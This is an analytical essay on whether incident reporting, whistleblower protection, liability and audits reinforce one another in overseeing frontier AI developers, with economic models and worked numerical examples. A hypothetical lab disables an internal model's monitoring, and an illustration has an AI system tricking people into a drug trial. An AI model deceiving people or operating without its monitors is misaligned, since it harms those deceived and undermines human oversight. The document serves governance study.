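# Do incident reporting, whistleblowing, liability and audits reinforce one another in AI safety?

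## Four ways of checking AI companies, and what it means for them to reinforce one another

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. These companies, which policy writers call frontier developers, also do most of the safety testing of those models, so the public depends heavily on what they choose to look for and disclose. Outsiders have four main ways of checking them: incident reporting, whistleblower channels, liability and audits. Each can expose or punish a company whose safety work is poor.

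Lawmakers have begun to combine several ways of checking AI companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53 and in force since 1 January 2026, combines published safety plans with incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Supporters often describe such combinations as mutually reinforcing. The phrase can mean more than one thing, and it doesn't rule out that a company might satisfy every check separately and still be dangerous.

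### The four levers

Incident reporting requires a developer to tell a public agency when something goes seriously wrong with its model. Under SB 53, the developer normally has 15 days to do so, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that such reports let an agency learn of harms that nobody had thought to list in advance. The duty requires little beyond the report itself. In the European Union, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, the AI Act requires a provider to investigate a serious incident but does not specifically require the provider of an AI system to report what the investigation found. The best-known weakness of incident reporting is that incidents go unreported. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low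 compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. Companies also cannot report incidents they fail to notice.

Whistleblower channels let employees disclose dangerous or unlawful conduct within the company or to a regulator, and include laws that forbid employers to retaliate. Employees can reveal facts that the company leaves out and no reporting form requires, such as a skipped test or an overruled warning. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The Initiative is an advocacy group, and its figures may not apply to AI safety, because fraud is illegal almost by definition while running an AI model recklessly may break no law.

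A disclosure forces no change until someone with power acts on it, and the person who makes it can lose a lot of money. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The company backed down after press coverage. That year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower law protects reports of illegal acts, while the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. SB 53 covers some of those risks, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection.

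Liability relies on people harmed by a model to sue its developer. If a claim succeeds, a court orders the developer to pay. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and the court must decide how much care was enough (the standard of care). Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful. Lawsuits also produce information, because each side must hand over relevant documents in a stage called discovery. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes insurance as the channel through which the liability system operates in practice, so much of the pressure on developers comes through insurers.

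Liability claims come only after the harm. Victims may also fail to prove, or even to recognise, that an AI system caused their loss, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA observed in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024). And a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of liability is a weaker deterrent where the possible harm is largest.

An audit can take place before anyone gets hurt. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a rigorous check in which outside experts, with deep access to non-public information, verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors then give a reasoned opinion, which the paper proposes grading by how much they had to accept without verification. Auditors see only what a contract or statute gives them access to, and they cannot block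 a release. Their opinion has more effect when a customer, an insurer or a regulator requires a favourable one.

The standard warnings about audits come from finance. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard to show what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients, and they worry that audits could become box-ticking. AI developers can also change their systems so fast that an accurate audit conclusion becomes misleading within days or weeks. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, describes their purpose as "confirming procedural compliance", which does not show whether the procedures reduce any risk.

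### Cosmetic safety

A hypothetical company, Calder, has published a policy promising to test every model before release, and it runs an anonymous hotline. An outside auditor has confirmed that Calder followed the policy for the two models it sells. An insurer read the audit, found no past claims, and agreed to insure the company. Meanwhile, Calder's engineers use a third, stronger model to write and run code on the company's own systems, and they have switched off the model's monitoring software because it slowed them down.

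None of the four checks addresses this. The policy concerns release, so the auditor never asked about internal use. Engineers who dislike the arrangement cannot name a law it breaks. With the monitor off, Calder would probably not notice an incident, so it has none to report, and no victim has come forward to sue.

Calder's policy, hotline and audit are cosmetic safety, which is safety work that satisfies the people who check it without lowering the risk. This may have happened without anyone at Calder lying. The cause is a shared blind spot, a fact that several levers miss for the same reason. The auditor, the insurer and the regulator all rely on Calder's own account of where its risks lie, and another check that relied on that account would miss the same fact. An engineer with legal protection for reporting dangers, and not only crimes, might notice and report it.

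Parts of the story have real counterparts. Brundage and colleagues describe the auditor's difficulty as one of completeness, since the auditor must be confident that nothing material is missing, and a change as small as disabling a safety feature can have large consequences. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 produces only "disclosure of intentions", while serious risk calls for verified compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, likewise expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

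### Joint use and complements

Saying that levers reinforce one another can mean either that two levers together give a better result than either alone, or that they are complements in the strict sense, where each makes the other more effective. Economists call levers substitutes when each adds less once the other is in place, even if using both is still best.

Let V be the amount of harm that a given set of levers prevents. Joint use is better when V(both) is larger than V(A only) and larger than V(B only). Levers A and B are complements when

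V(both) − V(A only) − V(B only) + V(neither) > 0.

Rearranging the condition gives V(both) − V(B only) > V(A only) − V(neither), which means that adding A prevents more harm when B is already in place than when it is not. The levers are substitutes if the total is negative, and their effects simply add up if it is zero. Some invented numbers, on a scale where 100 is all the harm at stake, show how much the two claims can differ.

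| Levers A and B | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and whistleblowers, each independently catching half of all dangerous practices | 0 | 50 | 50 | 75 | −25 |
| Whistleblowers who bring out documents, and courts that need them | 0 | 10 | 10 | 60 | +40 |
| Audits, and liability that makes a company stop writing its risks down | 0 | 40 | 30 | 35 | −35 |

The top row is the ordinary argument for several layers of defence. One lever may catch what another misses, so both together prevent more harm than either alone. But these levers are still substitutes, because they partly catch the same practices. Complements tend to work more like a chain, in which each lever needs the other. In the middle row, a court finds for the company if it lacks the documents, and the documents only embarrass the company if there is no court to use them. In the bottom row,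 the levers obstruct each other so badly that audits alone would prevent more harm than both together.

Whether two levers are substitutes or complements matters when somebody proposes trading one away. Giving up one of two substitutes loses less than the value it would have alone, because the other covers part of the gap. Giving up one of two complements also makes the remaining one less effective. Fixed costs do not affect the test for complements, because subtracting each lever's cost wherever that lever is used leaves the result unchanged. Two levers can therefore be complements and still cost more than they are worth. With four levers, the answer for any pair may also depend on which others are already working.

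### The main views

Bommasani and colleagues give the best-known statement of the view that these checks belong together. They describe their principles as a package and hold that transparency is often insufficient without verification, which they would get from third-party assessment and whistleblower protection. This is mostly an argument for joint use. At one point they treat two checks as substitutes, suggesting that a developer that tests enough before release and publishes a summary might be exempt from mandatory incident reporting. *Trust but Verify*, a follow-up by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), finds that California still needs stronger outside assessment and fuller information on serious incidents. Its contributors include people who have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports.

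Brundage and colleagues go further, writing that many of their recommendations "depend on or at least strongly benefit from" whistleblower protection, transparency rules and clear liability. They describe three ways these measures reinforce one another: disclosure rules make companies state claims that an auditor can test, a bounty gives insiders a reason to reveal what the company hid from the auditor, and an audit can later serve in court as evidence of reasonable care. These mechanisms are plausible, but the paper does not measure them.

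Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would rely mainly on liability. Because some catastrophes would be too large for any company to pay for, he would charge companies for the risk in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial tricks 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Compensation comes to $10 million. If the court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $2 billion, and Weil would add $20 million in punitive damages for each claimant. He would combine this with strict liability and with compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities.

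Weil calls the insurance requirement a bit of a hybrid, and he is right, because an insurer that asks a developer to demonstrate safety is doing something close to an audit. He also accepts that the scheme works badly if small disasters are unlikely to precede a large one. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he concedes that developers might work to eliminate the small disasters while doing little about the large one, which would cost them a lot and mostly make them look safer. His opponents Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law, which governs liability claims, mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives.

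In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes letting private certification partly replace liability. Certified developers would gain a safe harbour, which would shield them from tort claims over users' misuse of a model but not from other liability. One group that commented to NTIA feared "liability-washing", in which companies commission audits to escape liability. Brundage and colleagues think a shield is most justified when best practice could not have prevented the misuse. They warn that a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

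Other critics think that layering these checks mainly adds paperwork. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that SB 53's detailed public reports could impose heavy compliance burdens and expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the same law because it stops at disclosure and incident reporting. Both arguments can hold even if the checks don't substitute for one another, as long as the extra safety isn't worth the burden.

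In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, even though society relies on them to do so. A memo that records a danger may later help a claimant, so it is legally safer for the developer not to write one. He finds liability alone "in certain respects perverse" and proposes also giving government bodies or neutral experts the power to make sure that developers look for risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic about record-keeping and argues that thorough safety documentation reduces liability for responsible developers. The effect of keeping records depends largely on whether courts treat a full record as proof of care or as proof that the company knew about the danger.

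These camps overlap more than their titles suggest. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists Weil, Ramakrishnan and Ball as authors, although this does not imply that they agree with every claim in it.

### Kinds of evidence

Applying the test to frontier developers would require observing them with neither measure in place, with each one alone, and with both. California introduced incident reporting and whistleblower protection in the same law, so it is hard to separate their effects there. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect.

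Economic models show the assumptions under which these checks reinforce one another, such as that a company can pay for the harm it causes, and they apply to AI only as far as those assumptions hold. Statutes show whether information from one check may lawfully be used in another, but not whether anyone uses it. Field experiments and enforcement statistics record what firms actually did, but in industries where a violation is usually easier to define than unsafe AI development. Case histories from medicines and finance can trace the steps from a disclosure to a penalty, but they leave out the best-hidden failures.

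The record from AI is the most directly relevant to the question, but it is also the shortest. California will publish its first anonymised summaries of incident reports in 2027. Connecticut's trial of independent bodies that assess AI models, which *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes, runs from 2027 to 2030.

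## Economic models of liability and safety rules used together

Economists have studied how liability works alongside safety rules far more closely than any other pairing. A safety rule sets a minimum level of precaution in advance, and a company that falls short is not allowed to operate. An audit comes close to being a safety rule when a company needs a favourable opinion before it can sell its product, though none of the four levers is exactly one. The models therefore apply mainly to audits and liability, and hardly at all to whistleblowing or incident reporting.

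### Shavell's model

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations that should decide between liability and regulation. The first is who knows more about the risk. If companies understand their own dangers better than a regulator does, liability has an advantage because it lets them choose the precautions. The second is whether companies can pay for the harm they cause. A company with $10 million in assets has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond $10 million. The third is whether companies would be sued. Victims may, for example, be unable to trace the harm to its source, or each may have lost too little to sue. The fourth is administrative cost. Courts need to act only after an accident, while a regulator must check every company, including those that would never have caused harm.

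Frontier AI developers know much more about their models than any agency does, which favours liability, but the size of the worst harms and the difficulty of tracing them favour rules.

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell put everything except administrative cost into a formal model. A company spends x on care, and more care lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. The best level of care for society minimises

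x + p(x) · h

A company with assets y, whose victims sue with probability q, minimises something smaller:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

A firm behaves as if the harm it could do were only q · min(h, y), where q is the chance that it is sued, h is the actual harm and y is the firm's assets. For example, a firm that could do $100,000 of harm, owns $60,000 and expects to be sued half the time will take the care appropriate to a harm of $30,000.

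The regulator cannot observe h for each company, so it sets one standard for all, suited to the average. That standard is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

When a safety standard and liability both apply, each company takes the level of care that the standard requires or the level that liability makes worthwhile, whichever is higher. The most dangerous companies have the most to lose in court, so they go beyond the standard. The best standard is therefore lower than it would be without liability, which spares the safer companies some needless expense.

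Shavell illustrated this with companies whose potential harms are spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. Without liability, the best safety rule requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. The table shows how the best rule changes when companies also face liability.

| Assets | Chance of suit | Most harm a company takes into account | Better lever if used alone | Best standard alongside liability |
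|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $72,000 | Liability | $70.00 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $45,500 | Liability | $76.00 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $30,000 | Safety rule | $86.12 |

When companies have assets of $60,000 and an even chance of being sued, liability is too weak to make any of them take more care than the rule requires, so joint use is no better than the rule alone. Shavell's summary that joint use is "generally socially advantageous" therefore has an important exception for companies that can do far more harm than they can pay for.

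He also considered a regulator who knows something about the danger that companies don't. If the risk is worse than companies believe, the best standard is higher. If they already overestimate it, the best policy may be liability alone. Both versions assume that the regulator can tell how much care a company really takes, while models of detection and cosmetic effort do not.

### Three firms

The strict test for complements is easier to apply to a smaller example. All amounts are in millions of dollars. Firms A and B could each cause harm of 150, and firm C could cause harm of 50. Half care costs 2 and cuts the risk of an accident by 5 percentage points, while full care costs 6 and cuts it by 8. Victims always sue A and C, but they sue B only one time in ten.

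For A or B, half care prevents expected harm of 7.5 and costs 2, a net benefit of 5.5. Full care prevents 12 and costs 6, a net benefit of 6. For C, half care has a net benefit of 0.5 and full care a net loss of 2. Ideally, then, A and B would take full care and C half care, for a total net benefit of 12.5.

Under liability alone, A and C choose correctly because they bear all the harm they cause. B expects to pay for only a tenth of its harm. Half care would cost B 2 and save it only 0.75 in expected payments, so it takes no care.

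| Policy | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Half-care rule alone | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| Full-care rule alone | 6 | 6 | −2 | 10 |
| Liability and half-care rule | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 12 |

Liability together with the half-care rule is the best policy in the table. The rule makes B take some care, and liability leads A to take more than the rule requires. But their combined gain of 12 is less than the sum of their separate gains, 6.5 for liability and 11.5 for the rule, so the strict test gives −6 and the two are substitutes. Liability adds 6.5 where there is no rule, but only 0.5 where there is one. They are also substitutes if one counts only the harm prevented and ignores the cost of care. Liability then scores 14.5, the half-care rule 17.5 and the two together 22, so the test gives −10.

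No policy can achieve more than 12.5 here, so two levers can be strict complements only if at least one of them achieves less than half of that alone.

Economists often use the word "complements" more loosely. In the 1987 working paper of *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation: Substitutes or Complements?* (1990), Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson credited Shavell with suggesting that the two policies "complement one another in that their joint use can be preferred" to either alone. The policies in the three-firm example are complements in this sense, which is a reason to use both but doesn't show that either makes the other more effective. A legislature that gave up liability in return for the half-care rule would lose only 0.5, whereas one that gave up the rule to keep liability would lose 5.5.

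### Other reasons for using both

Kolstad and colleagues dropped Shavell's assumptions about bankruptcy and missed lawsuits. In their model the trouble with negligence is that a company doesn't know how much care a court will demand. It minimises

C(x) + A(x) · R(x)

where C is the cost of care, A is the expected cost of accidents and R is the probability that a court will find the company's care inadequate. Extra care now saves money in two ways. It prevents accidents, and it makes the company less likely to pay for those that still happen.

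A company that has a fairly good idea of the legal standard of care tends to take too much care, because a little more can free it from all liability. When the standard is very uncertain, a little more care hardly changes its odds of being held liable, and the company may take too little because a court might excuse it anyway. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology with a standard this uncertain. Frontier AI looks similar, because courts have had few chances to decide what reasonable care in training a model involves.

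A safety rule helps here because, under the model's assumptions, no court will accept less care than the rule requires. The company therefore stops factoring in the most lenient rulings and takes more care. The rule should require less than the ideal level of care, because if it required the ideal level, uncertainty about the court would normally lead the company to take too much care. Where companies are already too careful, adding a rule makes the outcome worse.

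Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a gap in its proof. The model multiplies the probability of liability by the average cost of an accident. But a company pays only when it loses in court, and courts demand more care when the activity proves more dangerous than expected, so the average payment in the cases it loses can exceed the average cost of an accident. The proof works if courts award damages equal to the foreseeable harm and if uncertainty about the standard of care is unrelated to how likely an accident was. Ewerhart and Schmitz call these assumptions mild, but they are less so for a new AI model, because a court may well learn only after an accident how likely it was.

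Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objected more fundamentally that a correctly chosen safety rule could achieve the ideal result by itself in the model of Kolstad and colleagues, so liability is unnecessary in that model. He also thought Shavell's result relied on courts repeatedly making the same mistake, since a court could multiply damages by ten if victims sue only one time in ten. Schmitz proved that when damages are scaled up in this way and companies are equally wealthy, using liability and regulation together is never better than using the more effective of the two alone.

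This objection is partly right for the three firms. If courts multiply B's damages by ten, to 1,500, B takes full care. Liability alone then achieves the ideal 12.5, and the half-care rule adds nothing. But B will take full care only if it can pay at least about 1,333, and it will take none if it can pay less than 400. The court must also know which firm tends to escape suit. If it multiplied everyone's damages by ten, C would take wasteful full care and the total would fall to 10. *Safety regulation vs. liability with heterogeneous probabilities of suit* finds that rules beat liability when the chance of suit varies enough between companies and the harm doesn't vary too much.

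Schmitz's own argument for joint use depends on companies differing in wealth. Poor companies ignore damages they could never pay, so they need a safety rule, while rich companies respond to liability. If the regulator must set one standard for all companies and enough of them are poor, using both rules and liability works better than using either alone. If the regulator could vary the standard by wealth, joint use would lose this advantage, because poor companies could face only the rule and rich ones only liability. AI developers range from start-ups to some of the world's richest companies, so his argument for joint use fits them better than his assumption of equal wealth.

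*The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2019) comes closer to showing that liability and safety rules are complements in the strict sense. It studies accidents in which potential victims can change their own exposure to the danger and money compensates them only in part, as with death or serious injury. In such cases, negligence liability alone works badly. Adding a safety rule can make liability work better by allowing courts to adopt a higher and more efficient standard of care, although this does not guarantee that the two meet the strict test for complements.

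In their model, too, the safety rule should be less strict than the standard the courts apply. This matches ordinary legal doctrine, under which breaking a safety rule can establish negligence but obeying the rule does not disprove negligence. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2007), in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges*, likewise observe that judges tend to be stricter than regulators where both are involved.

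### The case for making liability the main tool

Weil would use liability, rather than the tax economists usually recommend, to make AI developers pay for the risks they impose on people who have no say in them. Governments can tax carbon dioxide because each tonne does roughly the same damage, but nobody can measure the risk that a particular training run adds. Harm from AI, however, will often be traceable to a particular system, and courts could then make its developer pay.

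He also argues that liability has an information advantage over regulation. A regulator must estimate a system's dangers before release, while a jury does so after the system has failed in some revealing way. Regulators can require established precautions, but a developer that expects to pay for harm would adopt most of those anyway. Regulators cannot easily order a company to invent new ones. Under strict liability the developer pays for whatever risk remains, so it has a reason to look for new precautions. Negligence gives it much less reason, because a court would require only what careful developers already do.

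This would require changes to the law. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to allow awards many times larger than the compensation. Weil wants legislatures to settle the rules early, because companies change their behaviour in response to the liability they expect. He admits that liability would still not cover some harms. If one company publishes a model and a rival rushes out a dangerous system in response, no court would make the first company pay for the rival's accident. He accepts that direct regulation may be necessary for such harms.

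His plan also includes compulsory insurance. In comments on a draft of California's frontier AI report, Weil and Arnold (2025) argued that insurance probably won't work without liability. If they are right, insurance and liability may well be strict complements. A company that owes its victims nothing has little to insure against, and liability without insurance is much weaker once damages exceed the company's assets.

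Weil was responding to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which proposed a smaller role for liability. Ramakrishnan has since developed the objection that developers capture only part of the benefit of their work. Suppose a company releases a model that helps a few attackers break into computer systems but helps many more defenders protect theirs. Under strict liability, the company pays for the attacks and gets no credit for the defence. A court applying negligence could weigh the two. Weil answers that governments should pay for such benefits directly, with grants or tax credits, instead of excusing companies from liability for the harm.

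In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld also worries that strict liability would make consumers pay twice for some of the same cover, since many victims already have health or other insurance, and that the extra safety might not be worth the cost. In February 2026, Weil was still presenting liability as the central pillar of AI governance, according to Harvard Law School's notice of his talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

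### When meeting a rule should end liability

*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) starts from the same gap between what society gains and what companies earn. In the model, some companies have safe designs and others need costly precautions. Courts sometimes confuse the two, so a safe company may have to pay damages for omitting precautions it never needed. If the company earns much less from a useful product than society gains, that risk can keep the product off the market.

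A regulator can help by examining designs in advance and limiting the liability of companies whose designs it judges safe. This works only if the regulator is competent enough that a large share of the companies it approves really are safe. If even an unsafe design, approved by mistake and operated without precautions, would do more good than expected harm, approval should bar lawsuits altogether. Otherwise, approval should reduce damages without abolishing them. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that a complete bar might suit vaccines and other medicines but not aeroplanes.

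In the model, a company gets the protection only if its design is found to be safe. Completing a required procedure is not enough, which matters for the safe harbours in actual bills.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer prove that strict liability achieves the ideal result without regulation when companies capture the full benefit of their work. They need the regulator because companies don't capture the full benefit and the model assumes that governments cannot subsidise them. Weil disputes that assumption and points to the billions of dollars that Congress has already allocated. If subsidies can reach the developers whose work benefits others most, the argument for barring lawsuits is much weaker.

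### Harms too large to pay for or insure

Frontier AI fits all these models poorly because a single accident might cost more than any company could pay. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurer, a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. The combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers is around $1.1 trillion. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which leaves the economy largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. Ordinary cover is also shrinking. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies.

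Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a $20 billion bill would not ruin them, but a $1 trillion bill might. In Weil's drug-trial example, a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster meant an expected loss of $2 billion. An insurer whose policy stops at $20 billion expects to pay only $40 million, so even an accurately priced premium would reflect a fiftieth of the expected loss. In Shavell's model, liability this weak adds nothing to a well-chosen safety rule.

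Weil's punitive damages for near misses are meant to solve this problem. The $2 billion in his example covers the whole expected loss only if every such deployment leads to a small accident and a successful claim. If one in ten does, the award would have to be $20 billion, the most a company can insure, and if one in a hundred does, $200 billion. Liability for near misses can therefore substitute for liability for catastrophes when near misses are fairly common, but as they become rarer, the necessary award also becomes too large to pay.

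In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil proposes tying punitive damages closely to how far preventing the small harm would also reduce the large one, so that companies don't prevent only the small accidents. That would reward the right precautions, but a jury would have to estimate a relationship that safety researchers have not yet worked out.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume that companies can pay any award, and their conclusions change without that assumption. In their model, the award that makes an unsafe company take precautions equals the cost of those precautions, divided by the chance of an accident without them and by the chance that the court recognises the design as unsafe. If the precautions cost $100 million, the chance of an accident is 0.2% and the court is right 80% of the time, the award must be $62.5 billion. A developer worth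 $10 billion would ignore most of that threat because it could not pay the full award, so barring such a lawsuit would do little to reduce deterrence or encourage useful work.

The condition for barring suits completely also becomes unstable. It compares a system's benefit to society with the expected harm if the system is unsafe and lacks precautions. For a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $2 billion at a probability of 0.2% and $100 billion at 10%. Many systems might be worth more than $2 billion to society, but far fewer might be worth more than $100 billion. The choice between barring suits and reducing damages therefore depends on a probability that nobody can yet estimate well.

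For harms on this scale, then, prevention depends mostly on the safety rule, and the regulator who writes it usually knows less about the model than the developer does. Liability still helps deter the smaller accidents that developers can pay for. A bar on liability claims broad enough to cover those accidents would remove that deterrence, along with the near-miss lawsuits that Weil's plan for catastrophes relies on.

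## Models of detection, proof and cosmetic effort

Most models of liability and safety rules assume that a court or regulator can observe how much care a company takes. With frontier AI, this is often difficult because most of the evidence is inside the company, which can influence what evidence exists and who sees it. Models that drop this assumption show more clearly when mechanisms such as liability and audits are complements in the strict sense, and how a company can pass every check without becoming any safer.

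### Discovery and proof

Before a company pays a penalty for a dangerous practice, somebody has to discover the practice and somebody has to prove it. The expected penalty is therefore

chance of discovery × chance of proof × penalty

If a company faces a $100 million penalty, with a 10% chance of discovery and a 20% chance that discovery leads to proof, its expected penalty is $2 million. A better whistleblower channel might raise the chance of discovery to 30%, and giving courts better access to documents might raise the chance of proof to 60%. Either reform alone would raise the expected penalty to $6 million, and both together would raise it to $18 million. Each reform adds $4 million alone but $12 million when the other is already in place, so they are complements.

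But a larger expected penalty prevents harm only if it changes what the company does. Suppose a single precaution would end the danger. If it costs $10 million, neither reform alone makes it worth taking but the two together do, so they are complements in the harm they prevent as well. If it costs $4 million, either reform is enough and the second prevents no further harm, so they are substitutes. The case for combining reforms in a chain is therefore strongest for expensive precautions, such as holding back a finished model for months.

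Enforcement fails completely if any one step is missing. If an employee reveals a practice that breaks no law, no penalty follows, however good the reporting channel. One measure can sometimes accomplish two steps. A whistleblower who brings out documents raises the chances of both discovery and proof, so a separate rule on access to documents adds less.

### Parallel checks and shared blind spots

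Two auditors who look for the same defects don't form a chain, since either can find a defect without the other. If each independently finds half of all defects, together they find 75%.

Now let both rely on the company's own files, which leave out 40% of the defects. Each auditor can still find half of all defects, by spotting five-sixths of those that appear in the files. But the two now find mostly the same ones, and their combined share is

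0.6 × (1 − 1/6 × 1/6) ≈ 58%

The second auditor adds 8 percentage points instead of 25, and even a hundred auditors could not find more than 60% of the defects. Adding an employee who notices only one defect in five, but is equally likely to notice those in the files and those missing from them, would raise the first auditor's 50% to 60%.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for AI systems that audit other AI systems. If a system and its auditor each miss 10% of faults for unrelated reasons, 1% of faults escape both. If shared weaknesses let more than 1% of faults through, one auditor that fails for unrelated reasons catches more than any number of auditors with those weaknesses.

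Checkers that look separate often have more in common than their users expect. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that separately written versions of a program can fail together. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes a recent test by Kohli, in which nine leading AI models from seven families judged whether one statement follows from another. Their nine verdicts contained about as much information as two independent votes. That ratio applies only to those models and tasks, but an audit that relies on several AI judges could easily have the same problem.

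The number of levers therefore doesn't reliably predict how much they will detect. An extra lever helps most when its information comes through a channel the company doesn't control, such as an employee's own observations or an auditor's direct tests of a model.

### Effort moves to what others can measure

Companies also have a reason to concentrate on what the checkers can see. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who can measure only part of what a worker does. One of their examples is paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics fear that teachers will then drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

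An AI developer is in a similar position if auditors, insurers and regulators all check its documented tests and none of them can measure its open-ended search for unknown dangers. When measurement is accurate, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward comes down to

value of measured work − (unmeasured work displaced × value of unmeasured work)

Here "displaced" work is the unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose a unit of documented testing prevents $3 million of harm and a unit of open-ended research prevents $4 million. If each unit of testing displaces half a unit of research, the reward for testing should be $1 million per unit rather than $3 million. If it displaces a whole unit, the best reward is below zero, because each extra unit of testing leaves the public worse off.

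Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that an employer should offer no reward for measured work when unmeasured work is essential, both kinds of work compete for the worker's attention, and the worker will do a fair amount without a bonus. The last condition matters a great deal for AI, because relaxing audits to protect a company's voluntary research makes sense only if the company does such research. If it would do none anyway, documented testing doesn't displace any research.

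The result also reverses if the two kinds of work help each other. If each unit of testing produced tools that led to an extra half-unit of research, the best reward in the example would be $5 million. An auditor who insists on monitoring systems that work is more likely to have this effect than one who asks for written policies.

Another remedy is to restrict the competing activity, which Holmstrom and Milgrom find most useful where performance is hard to measure. For AI, this might mean forbidding companies to run powerful models internally without monitoring. An employer can also assign the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A developer could separate the staff who prepare for audits from those who look for new dangers, although its managers would still decide how much to spend on each group.

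Contractors who own their equipment have a reason to look after it even when the customer pays only for output, so the customer can safely offer them a stronger reward for output. Strict liability works in a similar way, because a company must pay for an accident no matter which kind of safety work it neglected. Strong liability therefore makes demanding audits less likely to distort a company's efforts. This protection is weakest for disasters that would cost more than the company owns.

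### A model of cosmetic compliance

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a company that sells an AI system to a business. The seller chooses how open to be to outside checks and how much to spend on preventing harm. The business will buy only if the seller's openness reaches a certain minimum. More openness would cost the seller money and make harm easier to prove, so the seller provides only the minimum.

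The seller's spending on real safety then depends on how likely evidence of harm is to emerge and how large the penalty is. Customers who can't easily switch suppliers have less use for evidence, so they monitor less, and the seller spends less on safety. Burnat and Davidson call the outcome "proxy compliance", which is close to cosmetic safety. The seller satisfies the visible requirement but prevents less harm than would be best for society.

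In the worked example, the chance of harm is 37.2% when switching is very costly and nobody audits the seller independently. The table shows solutions to the same equations for other policies. Audits and incident reporting have equal strength here, and each modestly raises the penalty the seller expects.

| Policy | Chance of harm | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 37.2% | 0 |
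| Independent audits | 28.3% | 8.9 |
| Incident reporting | 28.3% | 8.9 |
| Double penalty | 18.9% | 18.3 |
| Audits and incident reporting | 19.4% | 17.8 |
| Audits and double penalty | 3.0% | 34.2 |

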